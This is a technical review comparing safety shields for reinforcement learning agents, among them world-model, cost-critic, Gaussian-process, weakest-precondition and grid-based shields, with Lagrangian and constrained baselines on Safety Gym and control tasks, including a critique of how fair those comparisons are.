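In that later period, too, the Lagrangian agent was somewhere near the limit it had been given, while the shielded agents aimed for as few violations as possible. Its limit on discounted cost was 1, which at the study's discount factor of 0.997 permits a steady rate of one violation every 333 steps. After the first million frames, it had about one every 425 frames. The conversion between steps and frames is uncertain, but the agent was near its limit either way. The example commands in *AMBS* run for 500,000 steps where the study reports a million frames, which suggests that each action lasts two frames.

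### Shield or penalty?

The shielded agents differ from the baseline in two ways. They have a shield, and they penalize cost with a fixed coefficient from the first update. This coefficient is 1.0, or 0.8 with PLPG. The Lagrangian agent's coefficient starts at 0.01 and increases as violations accumulate.

Goodall and Belardinelli found fewer violations and a lower return on PointGoal2. A high initial penalty on violations could produce much of the pattern in the table without a shield, since Achiam and colleagues found that such a penalty can prevent violations while lowering return.

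The study does not include DreamerV3 with the penalty critic and no shield, which would separate the shield's effect from the penalty's. If that agent had about 10,000 violations on PointGoal1, the shield would have added little beyond the penalty, but if it had 20,000, the shield would account for most of the reduction in violations. Without totals for the plain shield, it is also unclear how many violations the shield prevents on its own.

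There is some reason to expect the shield to matter, because it stops the robot at the edge of an unsafe area however large the reward is. With a penalty, the policy has to learn to predict the cost of a route before it can avoid it, and it may still choose the route when the reward is large enough. But the shield relies on the same world model and cost predictions as the penalty, and these have had little data to learn from early in training, when most violations happen.

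### A shield with a cost critic and no dynamics model

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) builds a shield for Safety-Gymnasium from a learned cost critic, Q_b(s, a), without learning the environment's dynamics or predicting future states. The critic estimates the lowest expected cost that any policy could achieve after taking action a in state s.

The agent carries a risk budget, the expected cost it may still incur. At the start of an episode the budget is the cost limit, less an optional safety margin. At each step, the task policy proposes two actions, the probability of each, and the budget it wants to assign to each. The shield then does the following, leaving out discounting:

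1. It raises any assigned budget that is lower than the critic's estimate for that action, since no policy could keep to it.
2. It averages the two budgets, weighted by their probabilities. If the average fits within the current budget, the proposal stands.
3. If the average is too high, the shield mixes in the backup action, the one with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the average down to the budget.
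4. If even the backup action costs more than the current budget, the robot takes the backup action.

Suppose the current budget is 10 and the policy proposes two equally likely actions with budgets of 16 and 8. Their average budget is 12. If the backup action has an expected cost of 2, the shield gives it a probability of (12 − 10) / (12 − 2) = 0.2 and reduces the probability of each proposed action to 0.4. The new average is 0.4 × 16 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 10.

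After the step, the budget changes according to the critic's estimates. In a deterministic environment with an accurate critic, this subtracts the cost just incurred.

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield either accepts or rejects an action, rather than giving a costly action a share of the probability in this way. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues defend the mixture with a small example in which the limit is 0.5 and the rewarding action has a cost of 1. The best policy that respects the limit takes that action half the time, but a classical shield always blocks it.

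The method also resolves the conflict between the task policy and the shield differently. The shield is a differentiable layer on top of the policy, so training adjusts the policy according to the value of the shielded action. If the shield mostly replaces a proposed action with braking, that proposal is valued roughly the same as braking. The policy therefore has no reason to keep steering at the hazard, and the method needs no separate penalty.

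The proof bounds the expected discounted cost by the starting budget plus 2Δ_b / (1 − γ_c), where Δ_b is the critic's largest error over all states and actions and γ_c is the discount factor for costs. If γ_c were 0.99, an error of 0.1 would add 20 to the bound, four times the limit of 5 used in two of the tasks. The guarantee holds during training, but the bound is loose unless the critic is very accurate. A second result shows that shielding doesn't rule out the best policy within the limit, but it covers only deterministic environments.

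### Six tasks, three seeds

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their method, ProSh, with five constrained-optimization baselines. CPO and FOCOPS are trust-region methods. TD3-Lagrangian and its variant with a PID controller adjust a penalty weight on cost. PPO-Saute adds the remaining cost budget to the agent's state and adjusts the reward based on it. The team ran each method with three seeds and the default settings of OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, and presented the results as curves.

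In the two velocity tasks, Half Cheetah and Hopper, a robot runs as fast as it can under a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, the Point or Car circles a centre without crossing the boundaries. The Goal tasks are the kind described above.

| Task | Cost limit | ProSh's episodic cost | ProSh's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 10 | Below the limit throughout | Higher than CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Saute |
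| Hopper | 10 | Below the limit throughout | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, lower than PPO-Saute |
| Point Circle | 10 | Below the limit after a few steps | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, higher than PPO-Saute |
| Car Circle | 10 | Below the limit after a few steps | Slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS, higher than PPO-Saute |
| Point Goal | 5 | Below the limit on average, but not in every run | Lower than CPO and FOCOPS |
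| Car Goal | 5 | Below the limit on average, above it with the standard deviation added | Slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS |

PPO-Saute was the only method classed as safe on the Goal tasks, but it earned almost no reward. TD3-Lagrangian went far over the limit on both tasks. CPO and FOCOPS stayed closer to the limit but still exceeded it late in training. ProSh offered the best compromise between reward and safety of these methods, although three seeds is a small sample when a method's safety classification depends on the standard deviation.

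Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe ProSh's results on four of the tasks as "absolute safety", meaning that the cost stayed below the limit. A limit of 10 still allows violations in every episode. Even with a limit of 5, an agent that used up the limit in each 1,000-step episode would count as a success while committing 5,000 violations per million steps, about half as many as the shielded agent with the penalty critic committed on PointGoal1.

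### What the dynamics model adds

No experiment compares the two kinds of shield directly. ProSh's baselines are all constrained methods without a world model, and the 2024 study has no shield that relies on a critic alone. The reported numbers aren't comparable either, because one study counts violations over a training run and the other plots episodic cost against a limit.

The clearest benefit of a dynamics model is that the agent needs less real experience. Goodall and Belardinelli credit LAMBDA with showing that agents with a world model can converge on most Safety Gym tasks within one or two million frames, while agents without one typically take 10 million. The agent can enter a hazard in any frame, so a shorter run can mean fewer violations even at the same rate per frame. An agent that reached a limit of 5 violations in every episode for 10 million frames would finish with 50,000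 violations, more than the Lagrangian agent had in its long run on PointGoal1.

But that saving comes from the world model, and the Lagrangian agent has it too. The shield differs in how it measures danger: it predicts futures and counts the unsafe ones, while a cost critic estimates the average cost. Suppose one route is certain to touch a hazard for a single step, and on another the robot has a 0.5% chance of getting stuck in a hazard for 200 steps. Both have an expected cost of 1, so an accurate critic rates them the same. With an accurate model, the shield always rejects the first route and accepts the second about 95% of the time. Counting futures is closer to the meaning of a rule such as "never touch a person", though the average may be a better measure of wear on a machine.

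The world-model shield still relies partly on averages, because it uses safety critics for the second half of its 30-step horizon. A simple test would be to keep the agent, backup policy and penalty from the 2024 study but shorten the predicted part of the horizon from 15 steps to one, so that the shield relies almost entirely on the critics. If violations barely changed, the predicted futures would be adding little beyond what a critic provides. Goodall and Belardinelli list a closer study of the method's components as future work.

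Neither study reports a shield that reached zero violations during training. The lowest total in the 2024 study is 9,354, and ProSh targets a positive cost limit. Like the classifier that He and colleagues trained, both methods need examples of violations before they can recognize a hazard.

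## Control tasks with Gaussian-process, piecewise and partition models

The Atari and Safety Gym shields judge an action by sampling hundreds of futures from a neural network. Many control problems are small enough that a shield can instead compute a region that should contain every state the system might reach next, with a margin for model error, and check whether that region touches anything unsafe. For example, the state of a pole balanced on a moving cart consists of only four numbers, which are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

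Researchers have built such shields with Gaussian processes, piecewise linear models and grids. The methods differ mainly in how much an engineer must supply before training starts.

### Keeping a way back

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) proposed MPS, a shield that allows an action only if a backup policy could still recover the system afterward. In its cart-pole task, the cart has to move right at a target velocity while the pole stays within 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees) of upright. Before each action, the shield simulates that action followed by a number of steps under the backup policy. If the simulated pole returns to a stable position without exceeding the limit, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup policy takes over, which is safe because the previous check showed that it could recover from the current state. The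 simulation requires exact, deterministic dynamics, so MPS is an exact-model shield.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, keep this test but learn the dynamics. A Gaussian process predicts the value of an unknown function together with an uncertainty, which is small near the data and grows away from them. The program fits one Gaussian process for each state variable, to predict how much that variable will change in the next step. It then checks an action as follows:

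1. It starts from the observed state, with a small uncertainty for sensor noise.
2. It predicts the state after the agent's action, and then the states that follow under the backup policy, 20 steps ahead by default. Each prediction is a cloud of possible states. The program approximates every cloud by a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance, and feeds it into the next prediction.
3. It draws an ellipsoid around each cloud, 3.82 standard deviations from the centre.
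4. It accepts the action if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region and the last one lies inside the invariant set, a region that the backup policy never leaves once it is there.

The program learns the dynamics and the task policy from data. An engineer supplies the backup policy, the invariant set, the safe region, the size of the sensor noise and bounds on outside disturbances. The backup policy has to be simple, such as a linear rule that pushes harder the further the pole leans, so that the program can calculate the clouds with a formula instead of sampling them.

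With a tolerance of 0.0001 per step, the chance of a violation is at most 2% in a 200-step episode and 10% in a 1,000-step one. (The caption of the results table gives the tolerance as 0.00001, but the bounds in the table and the listed settings match 0.0001.) To certify the same tolerance by sampling with 99% confidence, a shield would need about 46,000 sampled futures with no violations, while the world-model shields use 512. In a timing test on cart-pole with 100 steps of look-ahead, the formula took 6.5 seconds, and sampling only 5,000 futures took 116 seconds.

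The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because an ellipsoid in several dimensions contains less of a Gaussian distribution than a one-dimensional interval of the same width. With four state variables, an ellipsoid of 3.82 standard deviations contains the true state about 99.4% of the time, not 99.99%. The stated tolerance is about right for a limit on a single variable, such as the pole's angle, since only the tail in that direction matters. When many limits apply at once, the real tolerance is looser than stated.

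The proof also assumes that the true clouds are close to Gaussian. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this with 5,000 samples per step. On the obstacle tasks, 13 of about 20 predicted steps failed the test, mostly the later ones. The departures from a Gaussian were small, and a test with this many samples detects even small departures, but the formula is an approximation here too.

### Ten tasks at the end of training

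Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten tasks with five seeds. A run took between several hours and a day. Of the two cart-pole tasks, one rewards balance and the other movement. In mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley without hitting a wall on the far side. In four obstacle tasks, a point moves to a goal around forbidden rectangles, and in two road tasks it has to keep to a speed limit. In hopper, a simulated one-legged robot must not fall.

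They compared it with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, both with a cost limit of 0.01, and with MPS and its extension DMPS (Dynamic MPS). The table gives the mean return with its standard error. For CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, the number after the slash is the measured probability of staying safe. All three shields had a measured probability of 1.000 on every task.

| Task | Gaussian-process shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
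|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, balance | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 / 1.000 | 188.0 ± 5.5 / 0.910 |
| Cart-pole, movement | 30.7 ± 10.4 | 43.2 ± 11.1 | 65.1 ± 23.1 | 152.0 ± 31.2 / 0.980 | 171.0 ± 7.5 / 0.811 |
| Mountain car | 91.3 ± 1.1 | 85.1 ± 8.2 | 81.2 ± 0.3 | −30.4 ± 6.7 / 0.995 | 73.2 ± 18.7 / 0.884 |
| Obstacle 1 | 32.2 ± 0.1 | 8.3 ± 34.5 | 32.7 ± 0.2 | 32.5 ± 0.3 / 1.000 | 32.9 / 1.000 |
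| Obstacle 2 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | −1.8 ± 3.2 | 20.2 ± 13.9 | 15.3 ± 6.1 / 0.939 | 34.2 / 0.000 |
| Obstacle 3 | 4.7 ± 6.4 | −0.7 ± 2.1 | 4.3 ± 5.9 | 8.6 ± 12.3 / 0.900 | 33.4 ± 0.1 / 0.148 |
| Obstacle 4 | 15.5 ± 6.1 | −1.1 ± 3.1 | 11.3 ± 8.0 | 8.6 ± 12.3 / 0.924 | 33.4 ± 0.1 / 0.000 |
| Road, 1D | 23.0 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 22.9 / 0.974 | 22.9 / 0.000 |
| Road, 2D | 23.9 ± 0.3 | 24.0 ± 0.2 | 24.0 ± 0.2 | 24.0 ± 0.1 / 0.969 | 24.1 / 0.073 |
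| Hopper | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 ± 10 / 0.976 | 624 ± 162 / 0.000 |

CPO stayed completely safe on two tasks and never fell below 0.9. PPO-Lagrangian was unsafe nearly all the time on six tasks. On the obstacle tasks this paid, since the direct route through the rectangle earned the highest return. On the one-dimensional road, PPO-Lagrangian broke the speed limit every time and earned no more than the methods that respected it, so its multiplier was evidently not working as it should. (CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also have identical returns, to the last digit, on obstacles 3 and 4. The two layouts differ, so one row may be a copying error.)

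On the cart-pole task that rewards movement, strict safety can reduce reward. The Gaussian-process shield earned 30.7, a fifth of what CPO earned with a 2% chance of a violation. MPS and DMPS had exact dynamics and still earned far less than CPO, so the learned model can't be the main reason for the shield's low reward. The backup policy steers the cart back to the middle of the track, which works against a reward for moving right.

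Goodall and Belardinelli count seven tasks on which their method had the highest return of the methods that were always safe. But two of these, balance and Hopper, are ties, and on obstacles 2, 3 and 4 the lead over DMPS is smaller than the standard errors. A fairer summary is that the learned model lost very little return compared with the exact one.

### Before the model is accurate

All of these figures describe the end of training. Goodall and Belardinelli write that their shield is perfectly safe "once the *n* GP models are properly calibrated", meaning that the models' uncertainty covers their actual errors. Violations occurred before that point. The program collects random experience before it has a model, and early models can underestimate their errors. The paper plots this period but gives no violation count, so readers can't tell from it whether the shielded agent had fewer training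 violations than CPO.

On cart-pole, the agent's policy reached its best performance more than ten times faster than CPO or PPO-Lagrangian. This is some indirect evidence of fewer accidents during training, since a shorter run leaves less time for them. But a short run can still contain many violations, as on Safety Gym.

The agent trains inside the learned model, where an unsafe step ends the simulated run and the agent collects no further reward. Goodall and Belardinelli found that the trained policies were still unsafe without the shield, although this training should teach them to avoid danger on their own. This shield therefore also has to stay on after training.

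### What the engineer supplies

Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. Because their method starts with a backup policy and an invariant set, they write that "we make strictly stronger assumptions" than CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which start with neither. The comparison with MPS and DMPS instead favors the baselines. Both need deterministic dynamics, so Goodall and Belardinelli ran them on the tasks without disturbances or sensor noise.

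The strength of the assumption depends on the task. In the obstacle and road tasks, the backup policy brakes. The invariant set is the entire state space for the obstacles and every state within the speed limit for the roads. In these tasks, the engineer only has to know how to stop the point and that a stationary point is safe, which is a modest advantage.

For cart-pole and mountain car, Goodall and Belardinelli calculated the backup policy from a linear approximation of the true equations of motion and computed the invariant set with software that requires a model of the system. The shield then treats the same dynamics as unknown. This is reasonable if an engineer understands a machine well near its resting position and poorly elsewhere, as is true of many real machines. But the experiments don't show that the method works when nobody has the equations, because the backup policy and invariant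 set came from them.

### Reasoning backwards from the rule

Another approach starts with the safety rule and calculates which actions could lead to breaking it. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) does this with REVEL, a system that learns no dynamics. For each task, the researchers hand-wrote a worst-case model that bounds the true physics above and below with straight lines. They also supplied a simple initial shield with a proof that it was safe. The proof is a set of states that includes every starting state, excludes every unsafe state, and can't be left while the shield is in control. REVEL lets the neural policy act if the worst-case outcome of its action stays in this set, and otherwise uses the shield.

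REVEL learns a better shield during training. Five times, it fits a new piecewise linear controller to imitate the neural policy, and a verification program proves the new controller safe. REVEL therefore has no violations as long as the hand-written model covers the worst case. It earned better returns than a version with a fixed shield on four of ten tasks, by a wide margin on two. It did better than CPO on four tasks and slightly worse on two.

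*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) replaces the hand-written model with a learned one. Its system, SPICE, fits a piecewise linear function that predicts the next state. At each step, SPICE approximates this function near the current state with a single linear formula and an error margin. It then works backwards from the safety rule to a condition on the next few actions; the least restrictive such condition is called the weakest precondition.

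Their example is a car with a speed limit of 1 that is now travelling at 0.9. Each step changes its speed by 0.1 times the acceleration, give or take 0.01, and the shield looks two steps ahead. Write a₀ and a₁ for the two accelerations. In the worst case, the speed is

0.91 + 0.1a₀ after one step, and

0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ after two.

Both must be at most 1, so a₀ can be at most 0.9 and the sum a₀ + a₁ at most 0.8. If the agent proposes a₀ = 1, the shield picks the closest value for which some a₁ satisfies both conditions. The paper gives this value as 0.8, assuming that the car can't brake. If it could, 0.9 would be allowed, because light braking at the next step would keep the car under the limit.

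The example also shows why looking further ahead can reduce safety. Each extra step adds 0.01 of possible error. For the car that can't brake, a horizon of ten steps allows only a₀ = 0, and at eleven steps no plan passes, although a car that kept its speed would almost certainly stay under the limit. SPICE then has to use a simple backup controller that doesn't always keep the system safe. In the experiments, a horizon of one step gave poor safety on most tasks, but very long horizons also increased violations on several, including mountain car and cruise control. Anderson and colleagues used five steps on every task.

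SPICE needs a formula for the unsafe region, but it doesn't need a dynamics model in advance or a backup policy that has been proven safe. The Atari and Safety Gym shields instead learn to recognize danger from safety labels. For an obstacle, the formula splits the safe area into overlapping pieces, such as "right of the obstacle" and "below the obstacle", and the plan has to stay inside one piece for all five steps. This rules out some safe routes around a corner. If the model's error stays within the margin with probability 1 − δ at each step, SPICE guarantees that the system is still safe after i steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^i. During the first round of training there is no model yet, so the agent acts without a shield.

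### SPICE, CPO and a cost critic

The REVEL and SPICE studies used the same ten tasks. The REVEL study used five seeds and 100,000 to 400,000 steps, depending on the task. The SPICE study used nine seeds and stopped each run after 48 hours. The table gives violations during training. DDPG is an ordinary reinforcement learning method with a penalty for violations. The cost-critic shield results come from the SPICE agent with its shield replaced by one that draws new actions from the policy until a cost critic accepts one.

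| Task | DDPG (2020) | CPO (2020) | CPO (2022) | Cost-critic shield (2022) | SPICE (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0 | 3.6 | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road, 2D | 113.4 | 70.8 | 103 | 64 | 41 |
| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 107.4 | 0 | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle 2 | 96 | 118.6 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
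| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |

The last two columns compare a dynamics-model shield with a cost critic on the same agent, which the Safety Gym studies never did. Anderson and colleagues report that SPICE had 73% fewer violations than the critic and 89% fewer than CPO, using a geometric mean of the ratios on the eight tasks with any violations. Two tasks account for most of both differences. SPICE had 6 violations on mountain car against the critic's 2,389, and 2 on the easier obstacle task against 124. Without those two tasks, the critic had about 9% more violations than SPICE on the same average, and CPO had 2.8 times as many as SPICE. The critic had fewer violations than SPICE on three tasks.

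The dynamics model made a very large difference on two tasks and little difference on the rest. The large differences are plausible because SPICE has the unsafe region as a formula, so it doesn't have to cause violations to learn what counts as one, and it only has to learn how a single step works. Where the critic did better, Anderson and colleagues suggest that the linear approximation may have been too crude, and that some accidents begin more than five steps before they happen, which a critic can learn to foresee.

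Returns appear only as curves. SPICE usually came close to CPO and did about as well as the critic.

The two CPO columns report very different results for the same algorithm on the same tasks. CPO had 3.6 violations on mountain car in one study and 2,374 in the other. On the noisy road, it had 8,526 in one and none in the other. The studies used different implementations and training budgets, and REVEL's CPO used a cost limit lowered from 25 to 1. These gaps are larger than most of the gaps between CPO and a shield, so the claim that a shield beat CPO by some factor on these tasks depends heavily on which study's CPO results are used.

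### Cutting the state space into cells

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) covers systems that combine smooth motion with sudden jumps. Its running example is a bouncing ball that loses a random 3% to 15% of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds a player chooses whether to hit the ball downwards, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The player must never let the ball come to rest, and should hit it as rarely as possible.

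The program divides the state space, here height and velocity, into equal square cells. For each cell and action, it simulates 0.1 seconds from several starting points spread over the cell (16 in the paper's illustration) and records every cell where a simulation ends. It marks a cell as unsafe from the start if any part of the cell is unsafe. It then runs the worst-case recursion that Alshiekh and colleagues used, with cells in place of states, until nothing changes.

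The program estimates only which cells lead to which. It assumes an accurate simulator, which an engineer usually writes from the physics. Even with an accurate simulator, the shield is too permissive if the sampled starting points all miss a dangerous cell that other starting points would reach. It is too cautious if the cells are too large, because one bad starting point makes the whole cell count as unsafe.

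In exchange, the look-ahead horizon is unlimited, which can matter for the ball. Once the ball no longer rises to 4 metres, it can never be hit again. But even if it loses 15% of its speed at every bounce, it takes about ten seconds, or 100 decisions, to come to rest. A shield with a 30-step horizon would not detect the coming failure until long after the last chance to hit the ball.

An unshielded controller trained with a penalty of 1,000 for a dead ball used about 48 hits in two minutes and was still not safe. Brorholt and colleagues tested shielded controllers on several systems, two of them industrial, and found them statistically safe with a moderate number of samples per cell. Agents that learned with the shield from the start did better than those given it after training, which fits the idea that late corrections push a policy into situations it did not encounter in training.

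### The cost of more variables

The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) gives 520,000 cells for the bouncing ball, which has two variables, or about 720 divisions per variable if both have the same number. At that resolution, a cart-pole, which has four variables, would need 270 billion cells. The number of simulations per cell would also grow, from 16 to 256 for each action if the program keeps four starting points along every axis.

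To shrink the grid, the 2024 paper describes the ball by its mechanical energy, which stays constant while the ball is in the air. Energy suits this problem well because it determines whether the ball can still reach 4 metres. Finding such a quantity takes some insight into the physics, though, and not every system has one. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), a later tool for systems of this kind, is designed to produce compact shields and again uses the bouncing ball as its example.

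REVEL doesn't need a grid, but its verification takes a lot of computing time. When the road task went from one dimension to two, the time for shield updates rose from 9,401 to 19,492 seconds, and on the noisy road it rose from 12,793 to 25,514. Training the neural network took about 1,000 seconds in all four cases. The doubling in shield update time is small compared with a grid's growth, but the road task is a very simple system, and on eight of the ten tasks shield updates already took more than 70% of the computing time. SPICE solves a few small optimization problems per step, one for each piece of the safe region, so adding variables increases its computing time relatively little. However, its linear approximation is accurate only near the current state, which limits the shield's lookahead.

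The computation for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times the data takes a thousand times the computation. Goodall and Belardinelli kept 1,000 points by default and could summarize larger sets with 500 representative points. Each state variable needs its own Gaussian process, and a space with more variables usually takes more data to cover. Goodall and Belardinelli expect the method to become demanding above about 20 variables.

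Their Hopper experiment, with 11 variables, had a different problem. They built a linear backup policy around the robot's standing position and searched for the largest region in which it could keep the robot, testing each candidate with 256 simulated runs. The region they found was tiny compared with the movements of a hopping robot, so almost every state looked unrecoverable and the shield overrode the agent at every step. The robot stayed safe, but its return of 1,000 was the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps, and MPS and DMPS earned the same. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that such systems may need learned backup policies that work over larger regions, and they regard verifying large invariant sets for them as an open problem.

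## Whether the comparisons with constrained methods are fair

In most of the studies covered so far, the shielded agent committed fewer violations than the constrained one. Checking every action may work better than penalizing unsafe ones. The gap could also be due to chance, or to the constrained agent having a looser safety goal, less information or poor tuning.

### The limit given to the baseline

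Benchmarks on Safety-Gymnasium often set a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, which allows 25,000 violations in a million steps. In the 2024 Safety Gym study by Goodall and Belardinelli, the Lagrangian agent committed 24,996 violations in a million frames on PointGoal1, compared with 9,354 for the best shielded agent. It looks as if the Lagrangian agent met its cost limit as intended, and the shielded agent committed fewer violations only because it had a stricter goal.

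The study's settings rule this out. The Lagrangian agent's limit on discounted cost allows only about 3 violations per 1,000 steps, or 3,000 per million steps (1,500 per million frames if each action lasts two frames). The agent committed 8 to 17 times that many.

The match with 25,000 is a coincidence and does not occur in the other runs. On PointGoal2, a limit of 25 per episode would allow 37,500 violations in the 1.5 million frames, and the agent committed 52,157. On PointGoal1, the same limit would allow 250,000 over ten million frames, and the agent committed 46,153.

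The limit may still explain part of the gap in the long runs, because the Lagrangian agent was close to it after the first million frames and then had little incentive to improve. But if the long runs began like the short ones, 38% to 58% of the difference between the Lagrangian agent and each shielded agent arose in those first million frames, when the Lagrangian agent was far above its limit.

A better test is to run the baseline at several cost limits and measure how much return it loses at each. Setting the limit to zero would not make the comparison fair, because the cost minus the limit would then never be negative and the Lagrange multiplier could only rise or stay the same. The penalty raised by a few early accidents would last for the rest of training, however careful the agent became.

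### What each method had to work with

The shield often starts with more information than the constrained baseline, such as the engineer's backup policy in the Gaussian-process study, the formula for the unsafe region in SPICE, or the proven initial shield in REVEL. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* offers strict guarantees only when the safety dynamics are known.

Researchers could give the constrained agent some of this information, for instance by starting its training from the engineer's backup policy instead of a random one, or by treating leaving the invariant set as a cost. None of these studies reports such a baseline, so their results compare a learner that has an engineer's help with one that doesn't.

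The training budget also affects whether a comparison is fair. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are on-policy methods, which learn only from data gathered by the current policy and then discard it. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes PPO-Lagrangian as having more stable updates than off-policy methods such as SAC-Lagrangian, which reuse old data, but needing more samples.

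The choice of baseline can matter more than the shield. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the library's page of benchmark results, lists a cost of 25.80 per episode for PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1 after 10 million steps, with a limit of 25. At that rate throughout training, PPO-Lagrangian would commit about 258,000 violations. The shielded agent with the penalty critic committed 19,039 in its ten-million-frame run, which is 93% fewer than PPO-Lagrangian but 59% fewer than the Lagrangian agent with the same world model. Even without a shield, that Lagrangian agent would have 82% fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian. The PPO-Lagrangian result comes from a different version of the benchmark, so both comparisons with it are only a rough guide.

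The shielded and Lagrangian agents have the most equal information when both use DreamerV3. In these comparisons, the shield's advantage ranges from nothing on the diver deadline in Seaquest (five seeds) to 98% on KungFuMaster (one seed), with the Safety Gym results in between.

"Shield" also covers several ways of correcting an action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey that benchmarks these methods together, distinguishes projection from the replacement and masking described earlier. Projection swaps an unsafe action for the closest safe one.

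Shields that use the same model could get very different returns depending on how they correct unsafe actions. Suppose a car is travelling at 0.9 with a speed limit of 1, and the safe accelerations run from −1 to 0.9. If the agent proposes an acceleration of 1, projection changes it to 0.9, and the car speeds up to about 0.99. Replacement with full braking slows the car to about 0.8, while masking lets the agent choose from the safe range. All three keep the car under the limit. SPICE uses projection, Pranger and Könighofer's shields use masking, and the world-model shields use replacement. If one of them gets a lower return than CPO, the kind of correction may be the cause, but a comparison with CPO alone can't show that.

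The survey also states that its methods require a safety model, and that without one, only approaches that lack a safety proof remain. Most of the learned shields in the comparisons above lack such a proof, as do the constrained methods.

### How well the baseline was tuned

The performance of a Lagrangian method depends heavily on its multiplier. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using 10 seeds and 35 million steps for each, to obtain a curve for each task of the best return available at each level of cost.

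They then compared three ways of setting the multiplier at two cost limits per task. One used the fixed value that best fitted the limit, another used the ordinary gradient update, and the third used a PID update from control engineering, which also responds to the current size of the overshoot and to how fast the cost is rising. The study took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor core-hours. The table gives the return and cost on the four navigation tasks from the March 2026 version of the study, averaged over the last 5% of training.

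| Task | Cost limit | Fixed multiplier: return / cost | Gradient update: return / cost | PID update: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| PointButton1 | 10 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
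| | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| PointPush1 | 10 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
| | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |

The gradient update met the limit of 10 on all four tasks, while the PID update met it on only one. At a limit of 25, the PID update did better, meeting the limit on three tasks while the gradient update met it on one. A researcher who tested only one limit would recommend the wrong method for the other. No method met the limit of 25 on PointGoal1.

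PointGoal1 also shows how much the limit affects the return. When the limit rises from 10 to 25, the return of the agent with the gradient update rises from 6.6 to 22.8, about one extra point for each extra violation allowed per episode. A shielded agent with a return of 17 would look excellent next to the baseline with a limit of 10 but mediocre next to the one with a limit of 25, even though both baselines use the same algorithm.

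Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend testing every task at both a strict and a loose limit. They suggest 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, and 5 and 400 for the Half Cheetah velocity task. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh at strict limits. The limit of 10 on PointCircle1 and Hopper falls where the curve is steep, and the limit of 5 on Point Goal is below even the strict limit suggested for PointGoal1. So their results are little evidence of how ProSh compares with constrained methods at looser limits.

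*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) introduced the PID update because the ordinary gradient update oscillates and overshoots, and it reported the best results on Safety Gym at the time. Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, with the part that reacts to rising cost switched off. By their published formulas, when an agent's cost is 15 over the limit, the gradient update raises the multiplier by about 0.5 each time and the PID update by about 0.0015. That may be why the PID agent ended so far above the limit of 10 on PointGoal1.

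Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that both the classical and the PID versions of the Lagrangian update still oscillate and depend heavily on their settings. Their update, which uses a control technique that estimates and cancels disturbances, cut safety violations by up to 74%. That is the inventors' best case, but it is larger than any reduction that the shield with the penalty critic achieved over its Lagrangian baseline on Safety Gym. A constrained method with a better update might therefore achieve some of a shield's advantage over an ordinary Lagrangian agent.

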